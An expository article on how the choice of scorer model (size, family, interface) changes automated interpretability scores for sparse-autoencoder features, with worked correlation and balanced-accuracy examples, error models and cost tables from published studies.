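# How automated feature explanation scores depend on the model that does the scoring

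## How a language model scores a feature explanation

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe the internal parts of other language models. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers single out units in these lists and try to find what kind of text makes each unit active. There are too many units for people to inspect one by one, so researchers use language models to do it. An explainer model reads texts on which a unit is active and writes a short explanation. A scorer model, which can be the same model, then uses the explanation to predict where the unit will be active in other texts. The more closely these predictions match the unit's real activity, the higher the explanation's score.

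The score depends on the scorer as well as on the explanation, because a weak scorer can misapply a good explanation. This has been true since Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and then had GPT-4 score them. In its summary of the work, OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of explanations, which covered all 307,200 neurons, scored poorly. It also reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, meaning that, "according to GPT‑4", the explanations account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

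### Features and their explanations

Single neurons are awkward things to explain, since many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for better units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, which sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds the input as $\hat{x} = M^{T}c$. Training minimises

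$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the other pushes most entries of $c$ to zero. Each entry of $c$ is one feature, and its value is how active that feature is on the current token. In what follows a feature is any unit that someone wants explained, whether a neuron or an SAE direction.

Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of an SAE trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model, in the dictionary's arbitrary order. GPT-4 described one as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", which scored 0.55. Another description, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the predictions based on it correlated slightly negatively with the feature's actual activations.

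A July 2024 post on automated explanations by EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every text that activates the feature (high recall) but also many that do not (low precision). The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't". A good explanation names both contexts, and a good scoring method should give it a higher score than the other two.

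### Simulation

In simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer (here also called the simulator) sees the explanation and a text split into tokens. It does not see the true activations. For every token it returns a predicted activation, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $s_t$ over all tokens $t$:

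$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

A perfect prediction gives 1, an unrelated one about 0.

For example, a "stop" feature might have activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 on the text "We won't stop or pause", with each word counted as one token (the numbers are invented). Two scorers receive the same explanation, "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". Scorer A predicts 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. Scorer B predicts 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, as if the explanation covered the whole phrase. The true activations have mean 2 and a sum of squared deviations of 48. For scorer A, the sum of squared deviations is 64.8 and the sum of cross-products is 54, so the score is $54/\sqrt{48 \times 64.8} = 0.97$. For scorer B, the sums are 30 and 20, so the score is $20/\sqrt{48 \times 30} = 0.53$.

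Missing the weak activation on "pause" barely lowered Scorer A's score, because the large value on "stop" dominates the sums. The correlation would still be 0.97 if it had predicted 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0, since Pearson correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions. If a scorer predicts zero everywhere, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined, so whoever runs the scoring must decide what to record.

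The choice of test texts also affects the score. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice as "top-and-random", a mixture of texts containing the feature's strongest activations and random texts. They accept that the large share of top texts introduces a bias, but explain that it reduces noise when a scorer can process only a few texts per feature. EleutherAI notes that a simulator given the broad explanation "the word 'stop'" can mark every "stop" and still earn a high correlation, because the test set has few cases where "stop" appears and the feature is inactive.

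### Reading the simulation out of the model

There is more than one way to get the numbers $s_t$ from a scorer, and the scorer's interface determines which ones are available.

The all-at-once method uses a side effect of how language models read. At every position in a prompt, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The simulation prompt lists the text one token per line, with the word "unknown" after each token where its activation should stand. By the time the model has read the prompt, it has assigned probabilities to 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 at every one of those places. A program ignores the word "unknown", collects the probabilities $p_t(k)$ of the eleven numbers, and takes their weighted average:

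$$s_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_t(k)}$$

One pass over the prompt yields a prediction for every token, and the model need not write anything.

In the token-by-token method, each prompt contains the explanation and the text up to a single token, and the model replies with one activation for that token. This method needs only the reply and the probabilities attached to it, but it repeats the instructions for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100 test texts takes about 497,000 input tokens this way and about 105,000 with the all-at-once method.

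The numbers that the all-at-once method averages are inside the prompt, so the method can't be used when a provider hides the probabilities of prompt tokens, however capable its model is. Paulo and colleagues report that the providers of leading closed models hide these probabilities, so a researcher without a locally run model has to simulate token by token.

Another method is to have the model write out all the activations in its reply. EleutherAI did this with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and used extra software to force the replies into a valid data format. But written answers lose information. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on 0 and 40% on 8 for some token. The weighted average is 3.2, while the most likely written answer is 0. The same model with the same explanation can therefore get a different correlation depending only on how its predictions are read.

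Hidden probabilities have already shaped published scores. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write their explanations but GPT-3.5 simulate, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the same protocol step by step:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
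2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 with the activations, and ask for an explanation.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and have it simulate the feature on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones in which the activation varies.
4. Correlate the simulated activations with the real ones.
5. Skip any feature for which fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments show any variation.

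Cui and colleagues say they depart from Bills and colleagues at the third step because OpenAI's public interface returned the probabilities for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. They chose the weaker model as the scorer for a reason unrelated to how well it applies explanations, and a score of 0.55 from GPT-3.5 is not the same measurement as a 0.55 from GPT-4. Their paper is also unclear about its headline numbers. The main text describes the score as a prediction accuracy, but the protocol in the appendix yields a correlation. The main text also gives Llama 3.1 8B as an example of the explainer and identifies the scorer only as "another language model".

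Surprisal scoring, one of the alternatives that Paulo and colleagues propose, has the same limitation because it needs the probability of every token in a text. It measures how much an explanation helps a scorer predict the text, compared with a stock phrase ("Various unrelated sentences"), and then checks whether the explanation helps more on texts that activate the feature.

### Detection and fuzzing

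Detection and fuzzing ask the scorer for yes-or-no answers, which any model can give through any interface. Paulo and colleagues justify this simplification by the sparsity of SAE features. Each feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting its activations mostly means predicting whether it is active at all.

In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and a set of texts, only some of which activate the feature. Both EleutherAI's version and that of Paulo and colleagues use five texts at a time. The scorer returns a list such as [1, 0, 0, 0, 1], with a 1 for each text it classifies as matching the explanation. It does not have to identify where in the text the feature is active.

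Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees the explanation and texts with certain tokens marked by delimiters, and it returns 1 for a text only if every marked token fits the explanation. In the running example, "We won't <<stop>> or pause" is marked correctly and "We won't stop <<or>> pause" is marked incorrectly. To make the incorrect texts, EleutherAI marks randomly chosen tokens on which the feature is inactive, as many as are marked in the average correct text.

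For both protocols the score is an accuracy. When the two kinds of item are unequal in number, it should be balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating items answered 1}}{\text{all activating items}} + \frac{\text{non-activating items answered 0}}{\text{all non-activating items}}\right)$$

Fuzzing uses correctly marked texts in place of activating items and wrongly marked texts in place of non-activating ones. EleutherAI's detection set is unbalanced, with 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 20 random non-activating texts. A scorer that answers 1 to every text therefore gets a plain accuracy of 50/70, or 0.71, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by using 100 texts of each kind.

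The yes-or-no format still leaves room for the scorer's judgement. The detection prompt of Paulo and colleagues includes a solved example with an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The solution counts a text about a tackle and a guard as a match but not a text about a defensive end, though all three are football positions and none is a tight end. Explanations written by language models often contain such loose wording, and two scorers may interpret it differently.

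A scorer's tendencies matter more in some protocols than in others. Scorers A and B above differ by 0.44 in simulation. In detection they would probably agree on the text, since both predict some activity in it. In fuzzing they would disagree only if "won't" were wrongly marked, because scorer B seems to treat that word as part of the feature.

The protocols can give very different scores even with the same scorer, so comparing two scorers means little unless both ran the same protocol. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for all three protocols and computed rank correlations over 800 explanations. The correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One feature, which the explainer described as URLs containing query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. A fuzzing scorer only has to identify whether the marked tokens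 belong to a link, whereas a simulator must predict which parts of the link are active. Another feature, explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. The scorer recognised the marked "is" but could not tell from such a vague explanation which sentences would contain an active one.

### Rating how strongly a text expresses a concept

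*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating feature descriptions, uses the scorer as a judge. The scorer is given the explanation and a text, and rates the text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly expressed and 2 if it is clearly expressed. The texts come from a natural dataset, some from the feature's highest activations and some from lower ones. *FADE* then drops every text rated 1 and treats the 2s as concept texts and the 0s as non-concept texts.

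This turns the usual arrangement round. In detection the feature's activity supplies the right answers and the scorer is marked against them. In FADE the judge's ratings supply the right answers, and the question is how well the feature's activations separate the two groups. Write $A_c$ for the activations on concept texts and $A_n$ for those on non-concept texts. Responsiveness is the absolute Gini coefficient:

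$$G = \left|\,2 \cdot \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_c > a_n}{|A_c| \cdot |A_n|} - 1\,\right|$$

It is 1 when every concept text activates the feature more than every non-concept text, and 0 when the order is random. Taking the absolute value allows for neurons that respond to a concept with low activations instead of high ones. Purity is average precision:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

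where $r_j$ and $p_j$ are the recall and precision at each possible activation threshold $j$. It falls when texts without the concept also activate the feature strongly.

A single rating can change both scores substantially, as an example with four texts shows. Suppose a feature has activations of 8, 5, 2 and 0 on the texts, and a judge rates them 2, 0, 2 and 0. Three of the four pairs of a concept text with a non-concept text are in the right order, so responsiveness is 0.5, while purity is 0.83. If another judge gives the third text a 1 because it only hints at the concept, that text is excluded and both scores rise to 1.0. A cautious judge that often gives the middle rating can therefore make a feature look cleaner by removing the hard cases.

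The framework also measures clarity and faithfulness. To measure clarity, the evaluating model writes new texts based on the explanation, and Puri and colleagues check whether these texts activate the feature. To measure faithfulness, they alter the feature's activation while the model under study generates text, and the evaluating model judges how often the concept appears in that text.

### What a change of scorer can alter

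Scores serve several purposes, and changing the scorer can make them unsuitable for one purpose without affecting the others. It helps to distinguish four effects.

The level is the absolute size of a score or of an average score. It matters whenever someone applies a fixed threshold, as in OpenAI's count of neurons scoring 0.8 or above. A scorer that gave every explanation 0.1 less would lower that count even if the explanations were just as good. EleutherAI found that the level of detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations changed with the size of the scorer, although the scores still correlated across sizes.

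A feature ranking orders features by the scores of their explanations. People use it to decide which features they understand well enough to use and which need another look. Lowering every score by 0.1 doesn't change the ranking, but a scorer that handles single words well and grammatical patterns badly does, because it moves features for grammatical patterns down the list.

A scorer can rank rival explanations of the same feature. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for buffers. An explanation written from only the strongest activations describes things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. An explanation written from the whole range of activations also covers "buff" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.95 and 0.93. That gap is wide, but many rival explanations differ by only a few words, and their order can then depend on how literally the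 scorer interprets one phrase. OpenAI improved its scores by having GPT-4 propose counterexamples and revise its explanations, and any such loop depends on the scorer giving the better version a higher score.

Researchers rank explainers or SAEs by comparing their average scores over many features. Cui and colleagues, for example, report that their reweighted SAEs beat ordinary ones by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the layer of the model. Averaging cancels a scorer's random mistakes, so this ranking can be reliable even when the ranking of single features is not. It does not cancel mistakes that favour one side, for instance if the scorer gives higher scores to one explainer's writing style.

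Two scorers can differ in the level of their scores, their ranking of features, their ranking of explanations for one feature, and their ranking of explainers, and none of these determines the others. Suppose two explainers each describe feature X. Scorer C gives their explanations 0.80 and 0.76, and gives an explanation of feature Y 0.40. Scorer D gives the same three explanations 0.60, 0.64 and 0.30. D's scores are lower, but both scorers rank X above Y, so switching scorers doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know which feature is better explained. A researcher who wants the better explanation of X would choose a different one under D. If the same reversal recurs across many features, the ranking of the two explainers also reverses.

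## Choosing between a small and a large scorer

In the published experiments, scores usually rise when a larger model replaces the scorer and the explanations, test texts and protocol stay the same. The increase varies by protocol, and for some pairs of models scores do not rise at all. A model's size here means its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Llama 8B has about 8 billion and Llama 70B about 70 billion. The developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o do not publish these counts, so for those models "larger" in practice means more capable and more expensive.

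### What larger scorers gain

Bills and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the simulator in their work on GPT-2. Simulations improved as the simulator grew but remained worse than those by humans, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). The notes give no figures.

EleutherAI reported that detection and fuzzing scores depend on the scorer's size in the same way. It also argued that less capable, faster models can provide reliable scores, because the yes-or-no task is easier than simulation. Both claims can hold if a small scorer shifts all scores in a regular way. EleutherAI suggested that one could then estimate a calibration curve to convert one model's scores into another's.

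The clearest numbers come from Paulo and colleagues, who gave the same explanations to three scorers. The table shows the median score across features, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Scorer | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |
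| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

Moving from the 8B to the 70B scorer raises the fuzzing score by 0.06, detection by 0.04 and simulation by 0.03. Moving from 70B to Claude leaves fuzzing unchanged, lowers detection by 0.02 and raises simulation by another 0.04. So scores on the yes-or-no protocols seem to level off at or below the 70B model, while simulation, the harder task, still had room to improve.

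A second result on simulation supports the same conclusion. Paulo and colleagues measured the rank correlation between simulation scores and scores from their other methods on a set of 100 features, first with Llama 70B as the simulator and then with Claude. With Claude, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for fuzzing and from 0.31 to 0.38 for detection, and it rose by similar amounts for two other methods. A simulator that makes fewer random mistakes would produce this pattern. But the set is small, and all four rises depend on the same Claude simulations, so they count as one piece of evidence.

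In the table above, Llama 8B as the scorer has a median of 0.70 in both fuzzing and detection, and the middle half of its fuzzing scores runs from 0.60 to 0.81. Paulo and colleagues report the same figures for Llama 8B as the explainer in a companion experiment. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, especially as the appendix gives its passages on scorers and explainers the same heading. The simulation figures do differ slightly between the two experiments. We can trust the direction of the effect, which the paper's main text states separately and EleutherAI also found, but the exact size of the 8B model's loss in fuzzing and detection is less certain.

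If the figures are right, a median fuzzing score of 0.70 could come from weak explanations and a good scorer, or from good explanations and a weak scorer. Readers can't tell which from the published score alone.

Size mattered much less for embedding scoring, which Paulo and colleagues also propose but call under-investigated. In this method, a model converts the explanation and each test text into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the two serves as the prediction. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text is more similar to the explanation than a randomly chosen non-activating one. A model with 400 million parameters and one with 7 billion gave similar scores. One possible reason is that similarity mostly reflects shared subject matter, which a small model already captures, whereas detection requires the scorer to judge whether a text meets a stated condition.

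### How reading errors lower a score

A simple model of a careless scorer explains most of why small scorers give lower scores. A perfect reader, which applies the explanation exactly as written, answers 1 on a share $p$ of the activating items and 0 on a share $q$ of the non-activating items, so its balanced accuracy is $BA = (p+q)/2$. This can be below 1 because the explanation may be incomplete.

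A real scorer reaches the same verdicts but flips each one with probability $e$. On activating items it is right when the perfect reader is right and it does not flip, or when the perfect reader is wrong and it does:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

The same holds for $q$ on non-activating items. Averaging the two gives

$$BA_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(BA - 0.5)$$

An explanation that would score 0.90 with an error-free scorer therefore scores $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.86$ when the scorer flips 5% of its verdicts, and $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.74$ when it flips 20%. At 50%, the verdicts carry no information and every explanation scores 0.5.

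Scorer errors also narrow the gap between explanations' scores. If 20% of verdicts are flipped, explanations that should score 0.90 and 0.70 instead score 0.74 and 0.62, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 would reject both, although the first should pass.

If a scorer flips a fraction $a$ of its 1s to 0s and a possibly different fraction $b$ of its 0s to 1s, the factor becomes $1 - a - b$. An overcautious scorer that wrongly flips 10% of its 1s and makes no other mistakes therefore loses as much balanced accuracy as one that flips 5% of its 1s and 5% of its 0s.

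We can use this formula and the table above to roughly estimate how many verdicts Llama 8B flips. If we treat Llama 70B as the perfect reader, the drop in the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70 means that $1-2e = 0.20/0.26$, so Llama 8B flips about 11 or 12% of verdicts. The median detection scores give about 8%.

However, the quartiles don't fit a constant 11.5% error rate, which should narrow Llama 70B's interquartile range in fuzzing from 0.67–0.86 to about 0.63–0.78. The table lists 0.60–0.81 for the 8B model, which is wider than the 70B model's range. One explanation is that the 8B model makes many more mistakes on some features than on others, which would also change how the features rank. The other is that the row belongs to the experiment on explainers. A weaker explainer would lower the scores without narrowing their range, because the scorer's error rate would stay the same.

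Simulation has its own version of the effect. If a weak simulator's predictions equal a strong simulator's predictions plus unrelated noise, the correlation falls by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the strong simulator's predictions and $\sigma_n^2$ that of the noise. The step from Claude's 0.33 to Llama 70B's 0.29 would need noise with about 30% of the variance of the predictions, and the step to Llama 8B's 0.26 about 60%.

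A researcher can partly make up for a weak scorer by using more test texts. Random scoring mistakes shrink the gap between two explanations' scores, but sampling error stays about the same size, so it takes more texts to detect the gap. At the 11.5% error rate estimated for Llama 8B, about twice as many texts would restore the lost resolution. This works only for random mistakes. If the scorer always misreads a certain kind of explanation, more texts will make its score more precise without correcting it.

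### Vague explanations and wrong ones

Besides making fewer mistakes than a small scorer, a larger one may interpret the explanation differently, which can raise or lower the score.

A feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" might be given the explanation "expressions of persistence". A small scorer may not connect "we won't stop" with persistence. A large one may infer that refusing to stop is a way of persisting and that a bus stop is unrelated. Its answers then match the feature and the score goes up, even though the explanation never mentions the word "stop". The score now partly measures how well the scorer can guess what the explainer meant. That is acceptable if the same large model will later use the explanation, but misleading if a person will read the label in a list and take it at face value.

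Explanations that score highly with a strong scorer can still predict poorly when applied more strictly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked at the 0.6% of neurons with the best explanations by GPT-4's own scores. They treated each explanation as a claim about which text activates the neuron, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. About a third of the text that the explanations picked out did not activate the neuron, and they missed half of the text that did. This test differs from simulation in more than strictness, so we can't attribute the whole gap to GPT-4 filling in what the explanations left out. Atkinson and Feucht cite a related criticism from the same work, that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague.

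A capable scorer can also give a lower score because it applies a wrong explanation literally. Suppose a feature responds to every position in American football, but the explanation mentions only tight ends, and a fifth of the activating texts are about tight ends. A literal scorer accepts that fifth and rejects all the unrelated texts, for a balanced accuracy of $(0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6$. A looser scorer that accepts any football position gets 1.0. The literal scorer's low score is more useful because it shows that the explanation is too narrow.

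This may be why Claude scored slightly below Llama 70B in detection in Paulo and colleagues' table. The middle half of Claude's scores also covered a wider range (0.58–0.87 against 0.63–0.85), as one would expect from a scorer that gives precise explanations higher scores and imprecise ones lower scores. But the medians differ by only 0.02, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence for this explanation.

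Switching to a larger scorer can therefore raise the average score without improving measurement. To find the cause of a gain, a researcher can read a few dozen of the explanations whose scores rose most. The larger scorer is measuring better if these explanations are clear and the small scorer misapplied them, but it is probably guessing well if they are vague.

### Agreement with GPT-4o when the scorer rates texts

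In FADE, a framework by Puri and colleagues, the scorer acts as a judge. To find the smallest adequate judge, they had several models rate texts against existing descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They compared the ratings with those of GPT-4o, which they chose as the baseline because of its benchmark results. The table shows the percentage of texts to which each model gave the same rating as GPT-4o, separately for texts that GPT-4o rated 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly expressed) and 2 (clearly expressed). The "Valid" column is theirs. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average of the three rates, weighted by how often GPT-4o used each rating.

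| Model | Rated 2 by GPT-4o | Rated 1 | Rated 0 | "Valid" | Overall agreement (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (number of texts) | 19,716 | 24,766 | 243,233 | 100 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.9 | 22.1 | 63.8 | 8.8 | 57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3 | 9.9 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.6 | 14.6 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 92.6 | 31.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.3 | 44.8 | 93.4 | 88.6 | 88 |

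These rates measure agreement with GPT-4o, not correctness directly. When GPT-4o misjudges a text, a model that judges it correctly is marked wrong. GPT-4o mini may also agree more often because it comes from the same developer and shares GPT-4o's tendencies, whatever its ability.

The "Valid" column can't be the percentage of samples that were correctly classified, as the caption describes it, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the three class rates and must lie between the lowest and the highest. Llama 3.2 1B has a Valid value of 8.8, but its lowest class rate is 20.9. The column may instead show the percentage of ratings that came back in a usable format. Puri and colleagues ask for ratings of 15 texts at a time and retry once if the answer is badly formatted, and they found that the 1B model often failed to follow the required format when it wrote explanations. But on this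 reading, GPT-4o mini would have failed on over a tenth of the texts, which is a lot for a model that many researchers use for this kind of work.

Overall agreement with GPT-4o is a poor guide. GPT-4o rated 85% of the texts 0, so a judge that always answered 0 would agree with it 85% of the time, slightly more often than Llama 70B does. The agreement rates within each of the three rating classes are more informative. If a model's ratings were unrelated to GPT-4o's, these rates would add up to about 100%. The 1B model's add up to 107%, so it is barely better than guessing. The 3B model's add up to 158% and the 8B model's to 182%.

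Puri and colleagues conclude that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably insufficient for the best results. They still consider a 3B model viable for the ratings 0 and 2, which matter most because the framework discards texts rated 1. There is reason for more caution, because texts without the concept are so common. The 8B model gave a different rating to 18% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0, or about 44,000 texts. The table does not show how many of these received a 1 and how many a 2. If a third received a 2, about 14,600 texts without the concept would be added to the roughly 16,900 that both models rated 2, and nearly half of the "concept texts" would be wrong.

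If the texts wrongly labeled as containing the concept have the same activations as other texts without it, responsiveness falls in proportion to their share. A feature that should score 1.0 would score about 0.54. This matters because the framework tests faithfulness only for features that score at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. A weak judge could push sound features below that threshold and so exclude them from the faithfulness test.

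Larger scorers do not always agree more with GPT-4o. Llama 70B agrees with it on 93% of the clear examples but only 32% of the partial ones, while GPT-4o mini agrees on 79% and 45%. GPT-4o mini gives 2s less readily, and even the 8B model matches more of GPT-4o's 2s. The rating prompt asks for the lower rating when in doubt, and models evidently differ in how readily they choose it. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for most of their experiments because of both its cost and its performance.

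### What the larger scorer costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each. The table gives their token counts per feature and their dollar costs for all 100,000. The repeated tokens are instructions and solved examples, which are the same in every prompt.

| Protocol | Input tokens | Of these, repeated | Output tokens | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
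|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

In fuzzing and detection, Claude cost about nine times as much as Llama 70B and did not improve the median score. In simulation it raised the median score by 0.04 but cost about sixty times as much, $219,100 for Claude token by token against $3,600 for Llama all at once. The $31,500 in the third row is hypothetical, because the all-at-once method does not work with closed models such as Claude. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing simulation by Claude with fuzzing and detection by Llama 70B, since each model does those tasks well. In that comparison, fuzzing is over 300 times cheaper.

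The dollar figures belong to two models from 2024 and are now history, but the token counts can be combined with any current price list. With $P_{in}$ and $P_{out}$ as the prices in dollars per million input and output tokens, scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each costs

$$0.1 \times (T_{in}P_{in} + T_{out}P_{out})$$

dollars, where $T_{in}$ and $T_{out}$ are the token counts per feature from the table. For fuzzing this is $1{,}960\,P_{in} + 24.9\,P_{out}$. The Claude column corresponds to prices of $3 and $15, and the Llama column to about $0.34 and $0.39. A scorer at $1 and $5, to take round numbers, would cost about $2,100 for fuzzing and $73,000 for token-by-token simulation.

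Several things can move the real bill away from these estimates:

- The experiments of Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, which doubles every figure in the table.
- Some providers charge less for repeated input. It makes up about 70% of the input in fuzzing and detection and about 90% in token-by-token simulation, and the table allows no discount for it.
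- Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. At five texts per prompt, 100 texts take 20 prompts. If the scorer writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each, it produces 10,000 output tokens per feature instead of 249. At $15 per million, this alone adds $15,000 per 100,000 features.

Published costs also assume different amounts of text. In July 2024 EleutherAI put the cost of detection or fuzzing at $125 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are much lower than the estimates of Paulo and colleagues, but they assume only five texts per feature. For 100,000 features with 100 texts each, the Claude figure becomes about $5,100, close to the estimate of Paulo and colleagues.

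Running an open model also takes time. EleutherAI found that a compressed Llama 3 70B took 4.3 seconds to score a prompt of five texts on one graphics card. Scoring 100 texts for each of 100,000 features would take 99 days if the prompts ran one at a time, so a researcher would have to process many in parallel or use several cards. The main practical argument for a smaller model is that it would take less time.

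The scorer sometimes accounts for only a small part of the total cost. Puri and colleagues estimate that rating 500 texts for a feature takes about 20,000 input tokens, or $0.003 with GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million. Having the same model write new texts for the clarity test adds $0.0012. But they estimate that computing time for the model under study costs $0.024 per feature, though they acknowledge that their setup was inefficient. At those prices, a scorer eight times as expensive would only roughly double the total cost, so there is little reason to choose a cheaper one.

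Embedding scoring with the 400-million-parameter model uses 4,000 tokens per feature, which costs about $50 per 100,000 features. Paulo and colleagues recommend it for quick comparisons while improving explanations and for initially separating good explanations from bad ones.

### Choosing among newer models

All the size comparisons above use models from 2024 or earlier. I found no comparison of scorer sizes among 2026 models, although one may exist. Recent papers tend to use a single scorer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line, throughout and cites earlier work on the effect of the scorer. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a study of an agent that interprets SAE features, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both writes and judges the explanations.

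The most recent evidence on a small scorer comes from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026). On ordinary web text cut at random places, an open 8B simulator reached a correlation of 0.194 over 49 features. The correlation was only 0.019 when each feature was paired with another feature's explanation, so the 8B model does use the explanations. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answer options instead of writing text, reached 0.331 on the same material. The two models differ in design as well as strength, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of size.

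The 2024 results also don't establish a minimum number of parameters for newer scorers. They suggest that beyond some point a better model adds little in detection and fuzzing, and a small model from 2026 may already be past that point. Checking this is cheap. At the prices above, fuzzing 200 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $12, or $25 with 200 texts per feature. It therefore makes sense to score a few hundred features on the same texts with both the cheap candidate and the best model the researcher can afford, then plot one set of scores against the other.

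If the small model only makes random mistakes, the points will lie around a straight line through 0.5 with slope $1-2e$. EleutherAI's calibration curve should have the same form. A slope near 1 means the larger model is not worth its price. If the slope is 0.8 and there is little scatter, the small model is still usable with more texts per feature and thresholds adjusted for scores that are closer to 0.5. Wide scatter is harder to interpret because it can come from the small model misreading particular explanations or from the larger one guessing at vague ones, so the researcher has to look at the individual features.

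The money saved by using a small scorer may be better spent on more test texts per feature. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, with the scorer fixed, the random draw of test texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores for features of Pythia-160M, a small open model. When scores are this unstable, more texts per feature are the first use for a larger budget.

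## Choosing between model families

Two capable scorers from different developers can disagree about as much as a small and a large scorer from the same developer. In the largest comparison below, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave an average fuzzing score 0.05 higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, using Llama 70B instead of Llama 8B raised the score by 0.06. A gap like this can come from the models themselves or from differences in the explanations, the test texts or the prompt.

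### Gemini and Llama on stored fuzzing runs

The public website Neuronpedia displays SAE features with their explanations and scores, and keeps the scorers' individual answers. Chen collected these answers for 500 random features of an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and for the first 50 features of the same SAE. In each run the scorer judged 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, recomputed from the answers.

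| Scorer | 500 random features | First 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.864 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 | 0.790 |

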